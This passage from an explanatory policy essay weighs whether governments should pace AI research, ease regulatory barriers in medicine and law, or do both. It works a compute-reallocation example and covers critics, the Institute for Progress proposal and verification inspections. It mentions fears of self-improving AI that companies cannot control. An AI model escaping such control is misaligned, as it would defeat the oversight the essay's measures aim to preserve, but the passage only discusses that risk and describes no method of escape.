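A delay may also be more useful now than it was a few years ago. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz used to think a slowdown was pointless, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents help the best safety researchers, and now thinks six extra months could be decisive. If agents are needed for good safety work, a pause should come when researchers have them and can still control them.

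Some critics object that pacing would delay medical cures and economic growth to prevent an acceleration that may never come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, instead thinks the letter is too soft. He doubts that security measures would help once self-improvement is seriously under way, so he does not think time to develop them would solve the problem. Others distrust the companies. A New York legislator told Axios that technology companies have a long history of paying lobbyists to oppose what the companies say in public.

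Fist and colleagues reply to the objection about growth that paced research could still be much faster than today's. If full automation would speed up progress tenfold, for example, a government could allow a threefold speedup. They add that chips and staff moved away from research that crosses their danger thresholds could go to applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They also warn that without a plan, a frightened public might demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centers.

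Moving chips from research to customers would slow research at first but could increase it later. Suppose research uses 70 of a company's 100 units of computing power, and a pacing rule moves 20 to customers. Research drops to 50 units, while customers get 50 instead of 30. If the company's total then grows in proportion to customers' use, it reaches about 167 units. Research, still with half the total, gets about 83 units, more than the 70 it had before the rule. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would therefore have to limit the amount of computing power used for dangerous research, not only its share.

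### Three choices for policy

Governments could ease barriers in regulated sectors, restrain AI research, or do both. Easing the barriers could help patients and legal clients who now go without help, and would narrow the gap between the AI the public can buy and the AI that hospitals use. But it would leave the laboratories' private lead almost unchanged, because the barriers contribute little to it. The best objection to easing them is that it would bring more money to companies whose own staff doubt they can control their strongest models, and give those companies' systems more access to hospitals and courts.

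Restraining AI research addresses the private lead directly. If models improve more slowly, a three-month head start is worth less, and regulators have more time to learn what is happening inside the companies. The best objection is that nobody can yet verify that everyone is complying. The letter's signers concede that the world lacks the tools to pace AI research, and the bills that would impose pacing in the United States could not bind a laboratory in China. A limit that only some companies obey could give the lead to the least cautious ones. Fist and colleagues therefore want the government to invest in verification technology now, including a data center where inspectors could fully check all activity.

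Doing both would resemble the Institute for Progress proposal, which would limit the most dangerous research while spreading existing AI more widely. The two policies support each other, because hospitals and law firms could use some of the chips that research no longer used. The best objection is that a government might repeal the signature requirements and never limit the research. A legislature can repeal a signature requirement in a single session, and AI companies would welcome the new business. Limits on research are harder because they require inspectors, agreed measurements and probably a treaty, and the same companies might resist them once the details became clear. Lawmakers could guard against this by delaying the repeal until the limits are in force, but patients would then probably have to wait for a treaty before they could renew a prescription without the signature.
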